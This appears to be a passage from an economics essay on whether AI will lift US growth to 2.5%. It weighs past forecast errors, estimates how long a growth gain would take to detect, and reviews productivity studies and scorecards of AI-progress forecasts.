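The economists in the survey seem to have been about as uncertain as the IMF's record would suggest for a single year. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual ranges, the middle 80% ran from 0.7% to 4.6%. The IMF's record implies an 80% range of 0.2% to 4.8% around a single-year forecast of 2.5%. For a five-year average, that range would be only about 1.5% to 3.5% if yearly errors were independent. The pooled range reflects both each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them, so the economists either expected errors to persist from year to year or disagreed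 a lot.

### The same exercise with the 1990s

Someone who thinks AI resembles the arrival of computers would choose different past forecasts for comparison. In early 1996, CBO and other forecasters expected US growth of a little over 2% a year, almost the same as today's baseline. Growth over the next five years was nearly two percentage points higher than they expected. By early 2001 they had built the faster trend into their projections, but it then ended.

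| Past forecasts | Average error (points) | A 2.0% baseline, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, three to five years ahead, 2004–17 | −0.5 | 1.5% |
| US forecasts made in early 1996 | about +1.9 | 3.9% |
| CBO's ten-year forecast made in January 2001 | about −1.3 | 0.7% |

The claim of 2.5% is 1 percentage point too high on the first comparison and 1.4 percentage points too low on the second, so the same baseline supports opposite conclusions depending on which past forecasts the reader thinks it resembles.

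The 1996 comparison is too favorable to the AI claim, because part of that forecast error came from unusually low unemployment. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computer boom raised total factor productivity growth by 0.65 points a year. Adding that to the baseline gives growth of about 2.65%, so the claim implies that AI will raise growth by roughly three quarters as much as computers did.

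The reader doesn't have to pick one comparison. Let p be the chance that the next few years repeat the late 1990s, and suppose that the IMF's usual bias applies otherwise:

expected growth = 2.0 + 1.9p − 0.5(1 − p)

At p = 0.21 the two corrections cancel and the baseline is right. Expected growth reaches 2.5% only at p = 0.42. History suggests starting much lower, at about 0.1, because forecasters missed one acceleration in almost fifty years, and it affected roughly five years of forecasts. At that p, expected growth is about 1.7%. To raise p from 0.1 to 0.42, news about AI would have to be about six times as likely to appear if a boom is coming as if it isn't.

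### How long it would take to see half a point

Growth data won't settle the matter soon. If the yearly errors are independent and typically 1.8 points, the average error over n years has a standard error of 1.8/√n. For a half-point gain to stand out by two standard errors,

0.5 = 2 × 1.8/√n

so √n = 7.2 and n is about 52 years. The wait depends heavily on the size of the gain:

| Lasting gain in growth (points a year) | Years of data needed |
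|---|---|
| 0.2 | 324 |
| 0.5 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 13 |
| 2.0 | about 3 |

After 52 years, a true half-point gain would pass the test only half the time, because chance pushes the measured average below the true one as often as above it. Reaching a four-in-five chance of passing would take about 105 years, or longer if errors persist from one year to the next.

The calculation also assumes that researchers know what the average error would have been without AI. If they estimate it from 14 earlier years, the estimate has a standard error of about half a point, which new data cannot reduce. Two standard errors would then be at least 0.96 points, so a half-point gain in one country would never be detectable.

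### What shortens the wait

Pooling countries helps less when their forecast errors are correlated, as they are when a global recession hits most of them together. If half of the variance in those errors is shared, 30 economies need about 27 years of data, and adding more countries could never bring that below 26. If the errors were independent, two years of data from 30 economies would be enough.

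Comparing countries with each other works better, because the errors they share cancel. Suppose 15 economies use AI heavily and 15 use it little, and heavy use adds half a point to growth. With the same errors, the difference would be detectable in less than four years. But the comparison would miss any gain that light users also got, and heavy users may also grow faster for other reasons.

Davis made this kind of comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*. Since early 2024, output per hour has grown 3.7% a year in the three US sectors most exposed to AI (information, finance, and professional and technical services) and 1.7% in the rest of the economy. Those sectors account for 16% of hours worked and 40% of the productivity gains. Across the European Union, Davis found no link between a sector's exposure to AI and its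 recent productivity growth. Within individual countries, the link was stronger in those where people used AI more, and the United States fit that pattern. Use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person is 3.7 times the world average in the United States and 1.8 times in Germany.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has affected national productivity figures, but the usage index covers only one company's product, and Davis describes the pattern as a correlation. Some of the gap between US sectors probably predates AI, because information and professional services were already among the largest contributors to productivity growth in the 2010s.

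That last fact comes from *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), who applied a stricter test with data up to mid-2025. An industry where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher typically had productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. But AI adoption explained only about 3% of the differences in how much industries' contributions to national productivity growth had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturers report using AI less. Çakır Melek and Miller took this as a sign that adoption was still spreading.

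Data on individual firms provide many more observations. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of executives at US firms, in which adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains, though measured gains lagged behind perceived ones. The gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs, which makes them harder to add up into a national total. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its output rises but the country's may not.

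### What would count against the claim

A single year's growth would be a very weak test of the claim. Suppose a reader considers the claim and the baseline equally likely, and growth in 2030 turns out to be 2.5%. With a typical miss of 1.8 points, the claim's probability should rise from 50% to 51%. Growth of 3.5% would raise it to 55%, and zero growth would lower it to 41%.

The share of work done with AI is a better test because it moves steadily and has a clear link to the claimed gain. Karger and colleagues' economists forecast that it will be 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if AI progress is rapid. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports 5.7% at the end of 2025, apparently on the same measure.

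Suppose AI cuts the labour needed in those hours by 30%, the saving that OECD staff used, and labour makes up 57% of costs, as in Acemoglu's estimate. Each extra percentage point of hours then adds 0.17% to output. A gain of half a point a year for five years is about 2.5%, which would require another 15 points of hours, bringing the share to about 20% by the end of 2030. The economists' central forecast of 10% implies a gain of about 0.15 points a year. On a straight path to 20%, the share would be 11 or 12% by the end of 2027. If it were still 8% then, the claim would hold only if the savings per hour were much larger.

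### Forecasts of AI itself were too low

The case for setting the old record aside starts with forecasts of what AI can do. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about the path to advanced AI, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

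| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
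| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were mostly higher than other people's but still too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of the forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Productivity forecasts in the 1990s were too low for a similar reason.

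Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* described a very fast path to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

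The six misses in Todd's table are also weaker evidence than six independent failures would be, because most of them have the same cause, the faster trend since 2024. Similarly, the forecasts for 2009 and 2010 all missed the same crisis. A record of 18 months during one acceleration can show that forecasters were slow to notice it, but not how often they miss accelerations in general.

### Whether the errors carry over to GDP

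Todd and most other forecasters also predicted correctly that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. The errors in the table are smaller for quantities further from the laboratory. AI researchers were off by nearly thirty years on mathematics, and superforecasters were off by about half a year on revenue. Use of AI at work was 1.7 percentage points higher than expected. On the assumptions used earlier, that extra use would produce a one-time increase in output of about 0.3%, which is too small to see.

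Annual sales of $100 billion are about a third of 1% of US GDP, even if every customer were American. Forecasters could have been wrong about those sales by a factor of two and still forecast GDP correctly. Sales may understate the benefit, because customers can gain much more than they pay.

Karger and colleagues' survey gives one way to estimate how much would carry over. The economists answered by February 2026, before much of the progress that Todd scored. Suppose that progress convinced them to move their odds on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress from 39%, 47% and 14% to 10%, 40% and 50%. If their growth forecasts for each scenario stayed the same, their average forecast would rise from 2.5% to 2.9%. So, given the economists' own views of how AI would affect the economy, a big surprise about capabilities would add about 0.4 points to their growth forecast, nearly as much as the whole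 claim.

People who favour base rates, meaning how often and how far similar past forecasts missed, can reply that the economists' scenario forecasts already allow for how slowly earlier technologies spread. The economists expected AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth to match that of the computer boom only by about 2050. On the related question of AI capabilities, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI speeding up AI research is not evidence that it will soon surpass experts in other fields, because progress there may depend on things like collecting data outside the laboratory. Capable AI would take longer still to raise GDP, because that also depends on its use in hospitals, building sites and government offices.

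The national figures have not settled the argument either. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw AI everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had just argued that the take-off was finally visible. Brynjolfsson explains the delay with a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganise and rises later. This is a reasonable account of earlier technologies, but it also makes weak data compatible with a coming boom, so it needs a date by which the rise should have appeared.

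Those who think AI breaks the pattern can reply that the detection calculation weakens Slok's point. If a half-point gain takes decades to show up in one country's growth, not seeing it in a few years of data is almost no evidence against it. AI's effects may also arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies, since factories had to buy motors and rearrange their floors to use electricity, while an office can start using a new AI model on the computers it already has. Use of AI at work has grown faster than most forecasters expected, and of all the forecasting misses, this one bears most directly on GDP.

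That last argument is the strongest, and it raises the odds of a boom somewhat. Rapid progress in mathematics and coding raises them less, because it would probably have happened whether or not firms were about to change how they work. If all this evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for a boom as in one that isn't, the chance of repeating the 1990s rises from 10% to about 18%, and expected growth from 1.7% to about 1.9%. If it is six times as likely, expected growth rises to 2.5%. Two people who agree on every figure in Todd's table can still differ this much if they disagree about how quickly firms will reorganise.

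Bolder claims about growth can be checked sooner. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and change the world very soon afterwards, perhaps with unprecedented growth rates. Growth two points above the baseline would stand out after about three years, and growth of 10% would stand out in the first year.
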